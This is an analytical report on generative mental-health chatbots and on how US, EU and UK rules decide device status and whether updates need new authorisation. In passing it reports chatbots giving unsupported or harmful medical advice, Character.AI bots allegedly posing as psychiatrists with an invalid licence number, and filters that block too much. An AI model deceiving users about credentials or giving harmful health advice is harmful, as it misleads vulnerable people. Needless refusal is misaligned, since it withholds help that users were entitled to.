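This role, which developers call retrieval-augmented generation, lets the chatbot answer questions that nobody scripted. A search program finds the passages closest to the question, and the language model writes an answer from them. In *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025) put 62 questions about cancer to chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. The website of Japan's National Cancer Center covered half of them. Without reference documents, the chatbots answered every question, and about 40% of the answers contained false or unsupported statements.

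When the researchers restricted the chatbots to the Center's pages, neither answered any of the 31 questions that the pages did not cover. Of the 31 questions that the pages did cover, the GPT-4 version answered 22 (71%) with no false statements, and the GPT-3.5 version answered 30 (97%), two of them with false statements. Twenty-two correct answers are too few to rule out a true error rate as high as 13%. Both versions used the same documents, so a supplier's model update could also change how many questions a deployed chatbot answers.

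Suppose users of the fictional chatbot ask 5,000 unscripted questions a month and its documents cover half of them. At the GPT-4 version's rates, it would answer about 1,800 and decline 3,200, including about 700 that its documents cover. A model with no documents would answer all 5,000 and get about 2,000 wrong. These rates are from 2024 and current models may do much better, but the trade-off between answering more questions and answering safely remains.

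Generative components also make unsupported statements when their source documents are good. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* describes a prescription-checking tool that gave false information on 19.7% of 213 prescriptions when it had no approved drug information to work from, and on 4.7% when it did. Eight of the ten remaining errors concerned drug interactions, mostly in patients taking more than two drugs. In *Clean & Clear* (2025), a chatbot that answers clinicians' questions from medical guidelines gave "very relevant" answers 84.6% of the time on set topics but only 43.8% when clinicians asked in their own words. Nearly all the other answers were still relevant.

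For the user with the tablets, the model might find a leaflet's advice on forgotten doses and reply, "You can skip it and take the next one at the usual time." This answer would pass a check against its source because the leaflet contains that sentence. But the advice is for someone who forgot a tablet, and this user wants to leave one out on purpose. The documents therefore have to suit the users and their questions as well as being correct. For example, weight-loss advice from an authoritative source was still wrong for Tessa's users.

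The advantage for the manufacturer is that a reviewer can trace each answer to a passage and count refusals. Marsfeldt and colleagues note that this makes the technical documentation simpler than it would be for free composition. Their example is Prof. Valmed, a chatbot for diagnostic and therapeutic decisions that answers from a controlled database and holds an EU certificate in Class IIb. They knew of no purely generative chatbot that had one.

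### Composing freely behind filters

If the model composes freely, the user gets a direct and sympathetic answer about the tablets, but nobody can predict its content, so safety depends on the filters. The makers of the generative Woebot screened messages and replies and gave the model written instructions not to diagnose or give medical advice. Microsoft, which hosted the model, also filtered hateful, sexual and self-harm content. Before the trial, testers playing 42 invented users found no violations of the safety rules, yet a few unwanted replies still reached real users. The trial also provides little evidence about open conversation, because the model wrote only short passages inside a structured exercise.

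Olisaeloka and colleagues found the most visible failures in products that relied mainly on written instructions to a general-purpose model. One of these, HopeBot, answered simulated suicidal messages with generic reassurance instead of sending the person to emergency care. Products with several layers of protection looked safer, but only two of the 21 studies they reviewed reported any formal monitoring for harm, so some failures may have gone unrecorded.

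Filters can also block too much. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, a 2026 pilot of a generative chatbot, reports that 8% of participants set off a safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and found that none of the participants needed contacting. At the same rate, if the fictional chatbot had 10,000 users a month, staff would have to review about 800 people. Another product, Clare R, is designed to flag too many messages and blocks further use of the app when it detects a safety concern, which protects people but also shuts out some who only wanted to talk. FDA's paper proposes tests that count excessive refusal as a failure. Excessive refusal is easy to measure because the software can log every blocked message, whereas a harmful reply that passes the filters looks like any other until somebody reads it.

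Human supervision catches more errors. Therabot's clinicians had to step in thirteen times to correct replies, including inappropriate medical advice. For the fictional chatbot, reading even one reply per conversation at two minutes each would take about 1,700 hours a month, the work of ten full-time clinicians. Without them, a patient-facing depression product that composes its replies freely ranks high on both of FDA's axes. Reviewers also have little precedent to draw on. FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) noted that the agency had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental-health devices, none AI-enabled.

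### A mixture for the fictional chatbot

The manufacturer can give the language model different roles in different parts of the product. On this evidence, it has good reason to use the model to understand every message, because scripts fail most clearly at this task and most of the old test results still apply when a model takes it over. It could also let the model answer general questions about depression and sleep from documents that clinicians have selected for these users. Questions about medicines, diagnosis and self-harm should get fixed replies.

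The separation has to happen in software, before the message reaches the part that writes answers. Telling the model to avoid medicines is weaker, because the model may not follow the instruction. For example, when Vossen and colleagues' assistant, another product in the 2026 review, detects suicide or self-harm, it bypasses the language model and sends a scripted reply with crisis lines. The fictional chatbot also needs to check for these subjects at every turn, not only at the start of a conversation.

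This arrangement gives up much of what makes generative chatbots attractive. Conversations will still feel scripted in places, and the chatbot will decline many questions that one that writes its own replies would answer well. The user who wants to skip tonight's tablet will be referred to a pharmacist, which is more useful than a breathing exercise but less useful than the pharmacist's answer.

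## Deciding whether the chatbot is a regulated medical device

Device law requires companies to control, test and report changes only to medical devices. If a chatbot falls outside the definition, its owner can add a generative component without asking a regulator. The fictional depression chatbot clearly meets the definition, but many similar products do not. Companies market most mental-health apps as wellness products, which the FDA has neither reviewed nor authorised.

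Suppose the same manufacturer also sells a scripted sleep and stress app with the slogan "Unwind and sleep better" and wants to add the same generative component to it.

### The US test and its exceptions

The US definition of a device is based on intended use. In 2016, Congress narrowed it to exclude software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease, along with some software that supports clinicians' decisions. FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some of the software that still counts as a device.

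FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), issued in January, says the agency will not apply device rules to a product that has only wellness uses and presents a low risk. Wellness uses include relaxation, sleep, self-esteem and weight management. A company may name a disease only to say that a healthy habit "may help to reduce the risk of" a chronic condition or "may help living well with" it, and medical opinion must generally accept the link. An app that tracks sleep, work and exercise can therefore claim to help people live well with anxiety, but a claim that it helps treat an anxiety disorder takes it outside the policy. The sleep app's slogan clearly meets the policy's limits on claims.

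It is harder to say whether the app would still be low-risk with a generative component. FDA's examples of risky products are physical: implants, lasers, sunlamps and a device that stimulates nerves. None involves harmful text, so a company could argue that a chatbot is always low-risk. That argument weakens as the app's conversations become more like therapy, because FDA also recommends checking whether it actively regulates products of the same type, and it regulates computerised behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders.

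The exclusion for clinical decision support is of little use for a chatbot that talks to patients. Software must meet four criteria to qualify, and the fourth requires that a health professional, not a patient, can independently review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software, as quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). CITI Program, a provider of research training, describes decision support for patients and caregivers as "generally device territory". In January 2026, FDA relaxed its enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, but only where the recommendation goes to a health care provider, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). The manufacturer could send the model's suggestions to a clinician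 instead of the user, but the clinician would need to see the basis for each suggestion, and a language model's explanation of its answer may not describe how it actually reached that answer.

Enforcement discretion is more promising for scripted products. FDA publishes examples of software that may meet the definition of a device but for which it does not enforce device requirements because the risk is low. One is an app that gives people with diagnosed depression or anxiety a "Skill of the Day" to practise when they feel worse. Another sends motivational messages to people recovering from addiction. The regulatory-software company RegDesk summarises one condition for enforcement discretion as helping patients manage their own illness without giving them specific treatment or treatment suggestions. A scripted chatbot with thirty approved coping exercises might meet that condition. Once a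 language model writes the answers, the manufacturer can no longer be sure that no answer suggests a treatment.

### The European and UK tests

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) also defines a device by the medical purpose its manufacturer intends, and its list of purposes includes prediction and prognosis as well as diagnosis and treatment. Its preamble excludes software intended for lifestyle and well-being. Under EU guidance, software must also do more with data than store, transmit or look it up to qualify as a device.

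Rule 11 of the MDR then assigns the risk class. Software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions is in Class IIa. It moves to Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to Class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Other software is in Class I, except for some that monitors the body.

The guidance *Digital Mental Health Technology*, which the UK regulator MHRA last revised in July 2026, covers the EU rules because they apply in Northern Ireland. MHRA concludes that almost all digital mental-health devices will be at least Class IIa under the MDR, so a notified body has to certify them. If the fictional depression chatbot began to answer questions about stopping antidepressants, a notified body could reasonably argue for the higher Class IIb, which is another reason to keep the generative component from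 dealing with medicines.

Under the MHRA's test, a product is a medical device only if it has both a medical purpose and enough functionality. Medical purposes include preventing a mental health condition as well as treating one. A company cannot avoid this by writing "low mood" instead of "depression" if the intended users evidently include people with diagnosable symptoms. Showing fixed content that users select, like chapters in a digital book, counts as low functionality. Interactive or personalised output, calculations that users cannot easily check, and any use of AI to process information count as high functionality.

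In the UK, a change of technology can turn a product into a medical device even if its purpose stays the same. A fixed course of reading for people with depression has a medical purpose but low functionality, so it is not a device. If the company puts an AI coach in front of the same course, the product becomes a device. The MHRA applies this distinction between low and high functionality even to signing in, where it treats a fixed form as low functionality and a generative chatbot that collects the same details as high.

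The consequences are lighter in Great Britain than in the EU. Great Britain still uses older classification rules, under which software that diagnoses is usually in Class IIa, but software that only delivers therapy tends to fall into Class I. Manufacturers certify Class I devices themselves and register them with MHRA. In Northern Ireland, a chatbot that only delivers therapy would need outside certification. Many app stores treat the UK as a single market, so MHRA tells manufacturers who use those stores to comply with both sets of rules.

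### When the replies go further than the claims

A user of the sleep app writes, "I've hardly slept since I started cutting down my antidepressant." The scripted version offers a wind-down exercise. The generative version might suggest going back to the old dose for two weeks and then reducing it more slowly. The app would still be marketed with the slogan "Unwind and sleep better", but for this user it would be managing the drug treatment of depression.

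In the United States, a product's design can be evidence of its intended use, so FDA does not have to accept the manufacturer's slogan. FDA would have a good case for a new intended use if the manufacturer had written prompts about handling depression or tested the app on depressed patients. The case would be weaker if the manufacturer had told the model to refuse such questions and a filter had failed, because that looks more like a fault in a wellness product. This is awkward because the user receives the same advice either way.

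The January 2026 wellness guidance gives FDA another argument. A product loses its wellness status if its "functionality" includes treatment guidance intended to inform or direct medical management, regardless of how it is advertised. However, this passage is in a part of the guidance about sensors that estimate measures such as blood pressure and blood glucose. The wording refers to "products" in general, so FDA could apply it to chatbots, but a company could reply that all the examples are measuring instruments. FDA would also still have to show that the chatbot's treatment guidance was "intended" to inform or direct medical management.

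Companies make their own judgements about whether their products are regulated. In 2024 Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative feature that analyses users' data and gives them personalised wellness recommendations. Dexcom said the feature needed no premarket submission, according to MedTech Dive. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told the same outlet that most generative tools now on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". When FDA consulted its digital health advisers in November 2025, clinician groups asked it to define "therapy" and "digital mental health medical device", according to *Paranoid Android*, the law firm AGG's review of the 116 public comments. The August 2026 discussion paper did not change the boundary.

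MHRA has gone furthest in dealing with the gap between claims and use. One of its examples is an app whose website promises only better well-being, but the manufacturer's social media posts suggest that it lowers the risk of depression, or doctors regularly recommend it to patients with moderate depression. The manufacturer must then either have the app regulated as a device, or remove the suggestions and make sure that nobody is using it for a medical purpose. Doctors' recommendations can therefore affect an app's status. MHRA also expects manufacturers to review every product change for its effect on device status, so the owner of the sleep app should do this before releasing the generative component. The example concerns promotion and use, but MHRA has not spelled out how it would treat replies that the software composes.

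The EU definition gives regulators less discretion. It bases the intended purpose on the manufacturer's label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation, so a careful manufacturer can keep these documents within the lifestyle category while the chatbot's replies go outside it.

Neither FDA's guidance nor MHRA's gives a rate at which stray treatment advice turns a wellness app into a device. If the sleep app had 50,000 conversations a month and gave such advice in one of every 500, it would do so 100 times a month without any regulator having examined it. A sensible owner would measure that rate before release. If the filters cannot bring it close to zero, it is safer to treat the app as a device.

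### Tessa's status

Cass and NEDA argued in public about their contract, and FDA has published no decision on whether Tessa was a device. Tessa's purpose is documented, since researchers designed and tested it as a prevention programme. It is also very unlikely that anyone had obtained authorisation for the upgraded version, because FDA said in November 2025 that it had authorised no AI-enabled device for mental health.

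The rest is inference. Tessa probably met the US definition of a medical device from the start, because the definition includes products intended to prevent disease. NEDA's charity status made no difference, since the definition depends on the product's intended use. The lifestyle exclusion does not seem to apply, because it covers only software unrelated to preventing disease. NEDA could have presented the programme as a way to improve self-esteem, which is a wellness use, but the published trial would have undermined that description.

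Even so, FDA would probably not have regulated the scripted Tessa. Its list of low-risk software includes programs that use someone's age, sex and behavioural risk factors to give preventive recommendations from established authorities, and a fixed course on body image seems no riskier.

The upgrade should have changed the assessment, but FDA's wellness categories could easily have missed the problem. Helping people with weight-loss goals is on the agency's list of wellness claims, and one of its examples of acceptable software tracks calories and helps users keep to a healthy eating plan. Tessa's advice to Sharon Maxwell was mostly of this kind. A regulator would have seen the danger only by considering the advice together with the intended users. (These examples come from the 2026 guidance. An earlier version, from 2019, applied while Tessa was running.)

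Under MHRA's current test, Tessa would have been a device even before the upgrade, because prevention is a medical purpose and Tessa used a classifier to choose between replies. In Great Britain it would probably have been in Class I, so the manufacturer could have certified it without an outside review. Device status would have made one company, most likely Cass, legally responsible for the change, but it would not have guaranteed an independent review of the generative component before users saw it.

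### Generative mental-health devices that FDA has authorised

As of September 2026, FDA had authorised no generative device for a mental health condition. The most direct evidence is the health department's statement that FDA had authorised no generative device of any kind. In *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, written for the app company veisund, Moen (2026) checked FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices on 29 September and found no generative mental health product among its 1,614 entries.

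The list is weaker evidence than it looks. Its newest entry dates from 29 June 2026, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, although FDA updated the list on 4 September. It therefore omits Motivista, a non-conversational prescription digital treatment for some symptoms of schizophrenia, which FDA cleared on 30 July. FDA also warns that the list is incomplete because the agency finds entries mainly by searching for AI terms in authorisation summaries and device classifications. In July 2025 the agency was still exploring ways to tag devices that use large language models.

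Official counts also depend on which devices are included. The health department's count leaves out the diabetes app UpDoc, which FDA put in the same product category as drug-dose calculators, according to the law firm Steptoe. FDA says it has authorised no AI-enabled device for mental health. The list, however, includes six AI-based aids for diagnosing autism (Moen, 2026, *can a chatbot diagnose you?*), and FDA's own November 2025 paper treats such aids as digital mental-health devices. None of these products is a therapy chatbot, so the count for generative therapy products is still zero.

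People can nonetheless receive therapy from generative AI under FDA oversight. The agency's TEMPO pilot exempts companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone.

### Rules for chatbots that are not devices

Most generative products that people use for mental health are general chatbots, which FDA does not regulate. State legislatures have moved faster, with Illinois banning AI-provided therapy in August 2025 and Rhode Island following in June 2026, Steptoe reports. The Illinois law lets licensed professionals use AI for administrative and supporting work but not to conduct therapy. It exempts self-help material that does not purport to be therapy, so whether it applies depends on a product's claims even more than under device law. The ban probably would not cover the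 sleep app, but the depression chatbot openly offers treatment, with FDA clearance, and appears to be at risk of violating the law.

Nevada's 2025 law prohibits companies from offering AI programmed to provide mental health care for which a person would need a licence. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, instead requires operators to tell users they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person could be misled, and to have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts.

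Utah's law comes closest to addressing scripted chatbots that gain a generative component. It covers mental-health chatbots that use generative AI and excludes those that only provide scripted output. A company that adds generative AI to a scripted mental-health chatbot can therefore become subject to the law even if its advertising stays the same. It must then disclose that the chatbot is AI, and it faces limits on selling users' health information and on advertising in conversations.

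None of these four state laws, as passed in 2025, requires a company to retest a chatbot after an update. Utah gives a company a defence against some legal claims if it keeps and files a written policy that provides for, among other things, testing before release and regularly afterwards. The policy is optional, and "regularly" is not tied to updates, so a company that tests every January could leave a February upgrade untested for eleven months. The future of state laws in this area is also uncertain, because President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 against state rules that obstruct a national AI policy. AGG thought it too early to say whether the order would succeed.

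Consumer protection and liability law apply whether or not a product is a device. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sent compulsory orders for information to seven companies whose chatbots act as companions, but such orders do not by themselves change a product. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI for practising medicine without a licence, alleging that its chatbots posed as psychiatrists and that one supplied an invalid licence number. The state is treating a chatbot's own replies as the offence, which device regulators have not yet done. About a dozen cases over ChatGPT's alleged role in suicides and other mental-health harms are also before a court in San Francisco.

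Under these rules, the FTC could have acted against Cass over Tessa more easily than against NEDA, because the agency's main statute generally does not cover charities. The rules also give companies only an indirect reason to retest. A company that adds a generative component to its scripted chatbot but still advertises a trial of the scripted version may be misleading its customers, because the trial tested a different product. It can avoid this by testing the new version or simply by deleting the claim.

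## Deciding whether the change needs new authorisation

An authorisation covers a device as the regulator or notified body examined it. The manufacturer may later change the device, but a big enough change needs new authorisation, and each legal system sets a different threshold. The manufacturer nearly always makes the first judgement about whether a change crosses it.

The fictional depression chatbot has a 510(k) clearance in the United States and a Class IIa certificate in the European Union. Its manufacturer wants to make three changes. The smallest corrects "breath in slowly" to "breathe in slowly" in one of the 500 approved replies. The second is a new intent classifier, a language model that would sort users' messages into problem categories, though every reply would still come from the approved 500. The largest is free-text answers, where the model would write its own replies to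 questions that the script does not cover.

### The US regulation

Under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), a manufacturer has to file a new 510(k) before it significantly changes a cleared device. A change is significant if it "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a "major change or modification" in its intended use. Because of the word "could", the manufacturer cannot wait until after release to find out whether the effect is significant. FDA also treats a large improvement as a significant effect, so a much better chatbot may need a new clearance.

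The regulation's examples are changes in design, material, chemical composition, energy source and manufacturing process, which offer little help with software. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) covers software changes with a flowchart and 24 worked examples. The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer can justify its decision in another way.

Before using the flowchart, the manufacturer must compare the changed chatbot with the version described in its most recent 510(k) clearance, not the version currently running. It must also identify why it is making the change, because a change intended to improve clinical results significantly or to reduce a known risk will probably need a new 510(k) whatever the flowchart shows.

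### FDA's questions in order

FDA first asks whether the change is solely to strengthen cybersecurity. If it is, and the manufacturer finds no other effect on the device, the manufacturer documents the change and does not need new authorisation. Requiring a passcode from remote users would qualify, but none of the three chatbot changes would.

The next exemption is for changes that only return the device to its cleared specification. Two FDA examples involve almost the same bug, in which a laboratory analyser merged new records with old ones. In the first, the specification was correct and the programmers had made a mistake, so the manufacturer could fix the code and document the change. In the second, the specification itself was badly worded, so the manufacturer had to rewrite it and continue to the questions about risk.

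For the chatbot, the list of approved replies is part of the specification. If clinicians approved "breathe" and someone mistyped it while loading the text, the correction restores the cleared product. If the typo was in the approved list, the manufacturer has to continue through the flowchart but will find no risk. A more serious typo would be an approved reply that reads "It is now safe to stop your tablets suddenly" when the writer meant "not". Correcting that one letter removes a serious hazard, so the manufacturer would have to consider whether to submit a new 510(k) and whether to report the correction to FDA.

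The third question is about new or altered risks. The manufacturer probably needs a new 510(k) if the change meets all of these conditions:

- It creates or alters a hazard, or a cause of one.
- The harm could be serious, meaning an injury that needs professional medical treatment, permanent impairment or death.
- The cleared device does not already control the risk effectively.

Free-text answers meet all of these criteria. A generated reply telling someone to skip an antidepressant is a new cause of serious harm, and the cleared chatbot has no protection against invented advice because it could not produce any. The manufacturer cannot argue that its new filters would catch the problem, since FDA wants it to rate the severity of the harm before counting protective measures. In FDA's closest example, a manufacturer adds another calculated measure to a monitor that records electrical activity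 in the brain. Misdiagnosis was already a known risk of the monitor, but an error in the new calculation would be a new cause of it, which is enough to require a new 510(k).

A low error rate would not change the answer either. FDA assumes that software fails systematically, so a manufacturer often cannot estimate how likely a failure is and must judge the risk by severity alone. For a generative component, however, clinicians can read a sample of conversations to estimate the harmful-reply rate, the share of conversations with at least one reply that could cause harm. But even a rate of one in 10,000 would mean five such conversations a month for the fictional chatbot, and the flowchart has no exemption for rare serious harm.

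The main danger with the new intent classifier is that it could miss a crisis. The cleared protection is still in place if the old crisis classifier keeps running and offers helplines as before, but if the manufacturer replaces it with the language model, it introduces a new way to miss a suicidal message.

FDA then turns to risk controls, the features that prevent harm. If a change adds or alters a control that is necessary to prevent serious harm, the manufacturer probably needs a new 510(k). In one example, the maker of an infusion pump splits a single blockage alarm into two more specific ones and has to submit the change. In another, the maker of a radiology archive that already prints a patient number on every page adds the patient's name. The name is a redundant control, so the manufacturer can document the change without submitting it.

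Adding a second crisis detector to the chatbot could resemble either example. The new detector is redundant if the old one was good enough, but if the manufacturer adds it because the old one missed too many people in crisis, the change is necessary for safety and should be submitted in a 510(k). Deciding which case applies requires data about missed crises, which a manufacturer may prefer not to collect.

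The last question in the flowchart is whether the change could significantly affect clinical performance. FDA's example is a heart monitor whose manufacturer alters the program that detects dangerous rhythms. The change needs a new 510(k) because it affects how many real events the monitor detects and how many false alarms it raises.

The chatbot's classifier has a similar role, since it decides which exercise a user receives. If the new classifier brought the same gain in accuracy as the generative version in the Woebot trial, and each conversation contained one such decision, it would put about 14,500 of the 50,000 monthly conversations in a different category. That would be a large change in the treatment people receive, even though the chatbot would still use only its existing sentences. By contrast, retraining the existing classifier to recognise some new slang might need no submission.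 FDA gives no percentage that separates the two cases, but it warns that completely rewriting a core algorithm may require a 510(k) even if the manufacturer's performance claims stay the same.

Testing comes last. If the manufacturer has concluded that no 510(k) is needed, routine tests should confirm this, and an unexpected result reopens the decision. If it has concluded that the change could significantly affect safety, it must still submit a 510(k) even if the change passes every test.

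### Filing the new 510(k)

A manufacturer cannot amend an existing clearance, so FDA requires a new 510(k). FDA offers a shorter version, the Special 510(k), for changes that leave the intended use and the fundamental scientific technology alone. The manufacturer could try this for the new classifier, arguing that one program for sorting messages has replaced another. The same argument would be hard to make for free-text answers.

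Even a full 510(k) may not succeed, because the manufacturer still has to show that the changed chatbot is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. There is no authorised generative device to compare it with, so the obvious comparison is the manufacturer's own scripted chatbot. If FDA decides that generated text raises different questions of safety, the manufacturer will need a De Novo request instead.

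The manufacturer can keep selling the scripted version during the review but cannot legally distribute the changed one. It can release the typo fix immediately because that change does not depend on the others.

### Letters to file and their misuse

When a manufacturer decides that a change needs no new 510(k), it records its reasons in what the industry calls a letter to file. The manufacturer keeps the letter in its own records, and FDA normally sees it only if an investigator asks for it. A later 510(k) should also describe earlier changes of the kind that the original submission covered, but the manufacturer may not file one for years.

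This arrangement is sensible for typo fixes. FDA could not review every correction to every cleared device, and US quality rules still require manufacturers to check and approve design changes that they do not submit. The weakness is that the letter's author works for the company that wants to release the change.

A manufacturer can misuse the letter by choosing the wrong baseline. Suppose the fictional manufacturer retrains its classifier every month, and each time 2% of messages move to a different category. Each of the twelve letters could accurately describe a small change from the month before, but by the end of the year more than 20% of messages could be in a different category than in the cleared version. FDA tells manufacturers to submit a new 510(k) when the cumulative effect of changes crosses the threshold, so the company would be wrong to rely on a twelfth letter.

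A manufacturer can also split a large change into steps. It could connect the chatbot to a language model that writes only greetings, then allow the model to rephrase approved replies, and finally let it answer questions. FDA expects manufacturers to assess simultaneous changes separately and together, but a company that makes the changes over a year can present each one as routine.

How the company describes the change also matters. FDA treats every software modification as a design change, whether the company calls it a patch, a bug fix or a tweak. Cass's chief executive described Tessa's generative feature as part of a "systems upgrade". An investigator who saw that phrase in a list of fifty letters would have little reason to open that letter.

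Because the letters are private, outsiders cannot tell how often manufacturers misuse them. Attempts to tighten the threshold have also met resistance. FDA first published guidance on the question in 1997. Its proposed update in 2011 caused such an uproar that Congress ordered the agency to withdraw it and start again, according to the National Law Review. When FDA issued the 2017 version, it said it did not intend to change policy significantly.

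### Changes to a device with an EU certificate

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) gives notified bodies a larger role in the decision. Under Annex IX, a manufacturer must tell its notified body about any planned substantial changes to its quality system or to the range of devices the certificate covers. The notified body assesses the plan, decides whether another audit is needed, and records any approval in a supplement to the certificate.

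Under Annex IX, manufacturers of Class III devices and some Class IIb implants need approval for any change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. This stricter rule does not apply directly to the fictional chatbot, which is in Class IIa. Its manufacturer's duties depend largely on the contract with its notified body. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 Proposal to Simplify the Medical and In Vitro Diagnostic* (2025) explains that notified bodies define a substantial or significant change in their own procedures and in their agreements with manufacturers. Two chatbot companies with different notified bodies may therefore have to report different changes.

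Under most such agreements, the manufacturer could record the typo fix and show it to the auditor at the next visit. It should tell the notified body about the new classifier in advance, and the notified body would probably want to see how often it sorts messages correctly. Free-text answers would need approval before release. If they touched on medicines, the chatbot could also move to Class IIb, which its existing certificate might not cover.

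The European Commission proposed a revision of the MDR on 16 December 2025. It would require notified bodies to sort changes into those that need no notice, those that need notice but no approval, and those that need prior approval, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025). The notified body and the manufacturer could also agree on some changes in advance. Simmons & Simmons' *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* describes a separate draft regulation that would make notified bodies' procedures more uniform. The main proposal was not yet law when MedTech Europe (2026), the industry's trade association, published its position in May 2026. Baker McKenzie expects a delay even after adoption, because notified bodies would first have to rewrite their procedures and contracts.

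The same proposal would end the five-year limit on most certificates. Renewal gives a notified body a regular occasion to look at the whole device, including small changes that the manufacturer did not have to report. MedTech Europe calls fixed recertification an artificial bottleneck, and it may be right about the paperwork. Periodic reviews would continue under the proposal, but if they became lighter or less frequent, more would depend on the manufacturer's judgement of each change.

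### The separate test for older EU devices

Many scripted chatbots may not have an MDR certificate yet. Under the EU directives that the MDR replaced, manufacturers could place much software in Class I and certify it themselves. The MDR moves most of this software to a higher class, but Article 120 allows older devices to stay on the market for a transition period. For a self-certified chatbot that moves to a higher class, this period ends on 31 December 2028, provided that its manufacturer meets certain conditions, including making no significant change to the device's design or intended purpose.

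Here "significant" has a specific meaning, set out with flowcharts in *Guidance on significant changes regarding the transitional provision under Article 120* (2023) by the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a body of member-state representatives. Correcting an error to restore software to its original specification is not significant, nor is an ordinary security update. Significant changes include a new medical feature that may change a patient's therapy, a major change to the software architecture, and an algorithm change that may alter the diagnosis or therapy.

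Free-text answers clearly fail this test. The new intent classifier probably fails it too, because a different category can lead to a different exercise. The consequences are harsher than in the United States because Article 120 does not provide for a quick review of the change alone. The manufacturer either leaves the old chatbot as it is or obtains a full MDR certificate for the changed one before releasing it.

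This can discourage safety improvements. MDCG lists adding an alarm system among its examples of significant changes, so adding a second crisis detector could end the chatbot's transitional status. In the United States, the manufacturer might only have to document the change. MDCG makes an exception for corrective action that a national authority has assessed and accepted, but this applies only when there is a fault to correct.

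The manufacturer has to justify its conclusion in writing and show the justification to an authority on request. A manufacturer with a notified body can ask that body to confirm in writing that a change is not significant. The maker of a self-certified Class I chatbot can write its own statement, which nobody else is required to review.

### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a third test: an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside certification. The fictional chatbot already uses a machine-learning classifier, so it would probably be high-risk even before it gains a generative component.

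Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider, here the manufacturer, did not foresee or plan in its first conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose. These requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment for such a change, even if only the current deployer keeps using the system, as the European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out. Changes that the manufacturer specified in advance are exempt for systems that continue to learn in use.

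CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, explains that a manufacturer that describes its product and likely changes broadly in that first assessment will have fewer substantial modifications later. The new intent classifier could therefore be a substantial modification for one company and routine maintenance for another. A manufacturer would struggle to show that it foresaw free-text answers in an assessment of a chatbot that could send only approved replies.

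The wording also leaves room for argument. Under Article 3(23), the change must affect compliance, while Recital 128, in the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to any change that "may affect" it, such as a new software architecture. When CERRE published its paper in June 2026, the European Commission had not yet issued its guidelines on the subject. CERRE points out that the EU's general guide to product rules lets manufacturers reuse old test results for anything the modification does not touch. A new assessment therefore need not involve retesting all 500 scripted replies, provided the script still works as before.

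Whoever substantially modifies the system becomes the provider of the modified version and is responsible for its conformity assessment. A charity that deploys the fictional chatbot could take on these duties by rewriting the language model's instructions, though few would expect to.

Releasing the new version as an experiment may not avoid the test either. Software companies often give a small share of users an updated version to compare results. CERRE notes that regulators could treat this as either research or deployment of a modified system. The Act's research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which has a separate route that includes a test plan, registration and informed consent.

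### When the AI Act's duties begin

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for medical devices. It left the rules on substantial modification unchanged, according to the official text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act will cover devices already on the market on that date only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) uses the phrase "substantially modified" to describe the equivalent rule for other high-risk systems. Regulators may read the two phrases the same way, but the Act defines only "substantial modification".

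The exemption gives manufacturers a reason to hurry. If the fictional manufacturer releases free-text answers in June 2028, it needs approval under the MDR but has no high-risk duties under the AI Act until its next significant design change. If it waits until September, the release itself triggers those duties, even though the later version may well be better tested.

The transparency rules in Article 50(2) for systems that generate text apply earlier than the duties that begin in 2028. Orrick reports that products released before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply, but the free-text component would have to meet the rules from its first day.

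The proposed revision of the MDR could change the position again, and Gleiss Lutz's *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR* calls some of its amendments fundamental. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would also amend Annex I of the AI Act, which lists the product laws that the Act works alongside, by moving medical devices to the part of the list where most of the Act does not apply directly. The Omnibus made this move for machinery in July 2026 but left medical devices where they were. For now, a manufacturer planning a release in late 2028 has to prepare for duties that may no longer apply by then.

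### Changes in the United Kingdom

Great Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 still follow the old EU directives. A manufacturer whose quality system has approval from an approved body must tell that body about any substantial change it plans to the system or product range. Class I devices have no approved body, so the manufacturer assesses the change itself, updates its technical file and keeps its registration with the regulator, MHRA, accurate.

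Therapy-only software is often in Class I in Great Britain, so a manufacturer could add free-text answers to a scripted therapy chatbot without outside review if it concluded that the chatbot still met the requirements and did not belong in a higher class. The fictional chatbot has a stronger safeguard because it is sold in Great Britain under its CE mark, so the EU notified body's decision also applies to the British version.

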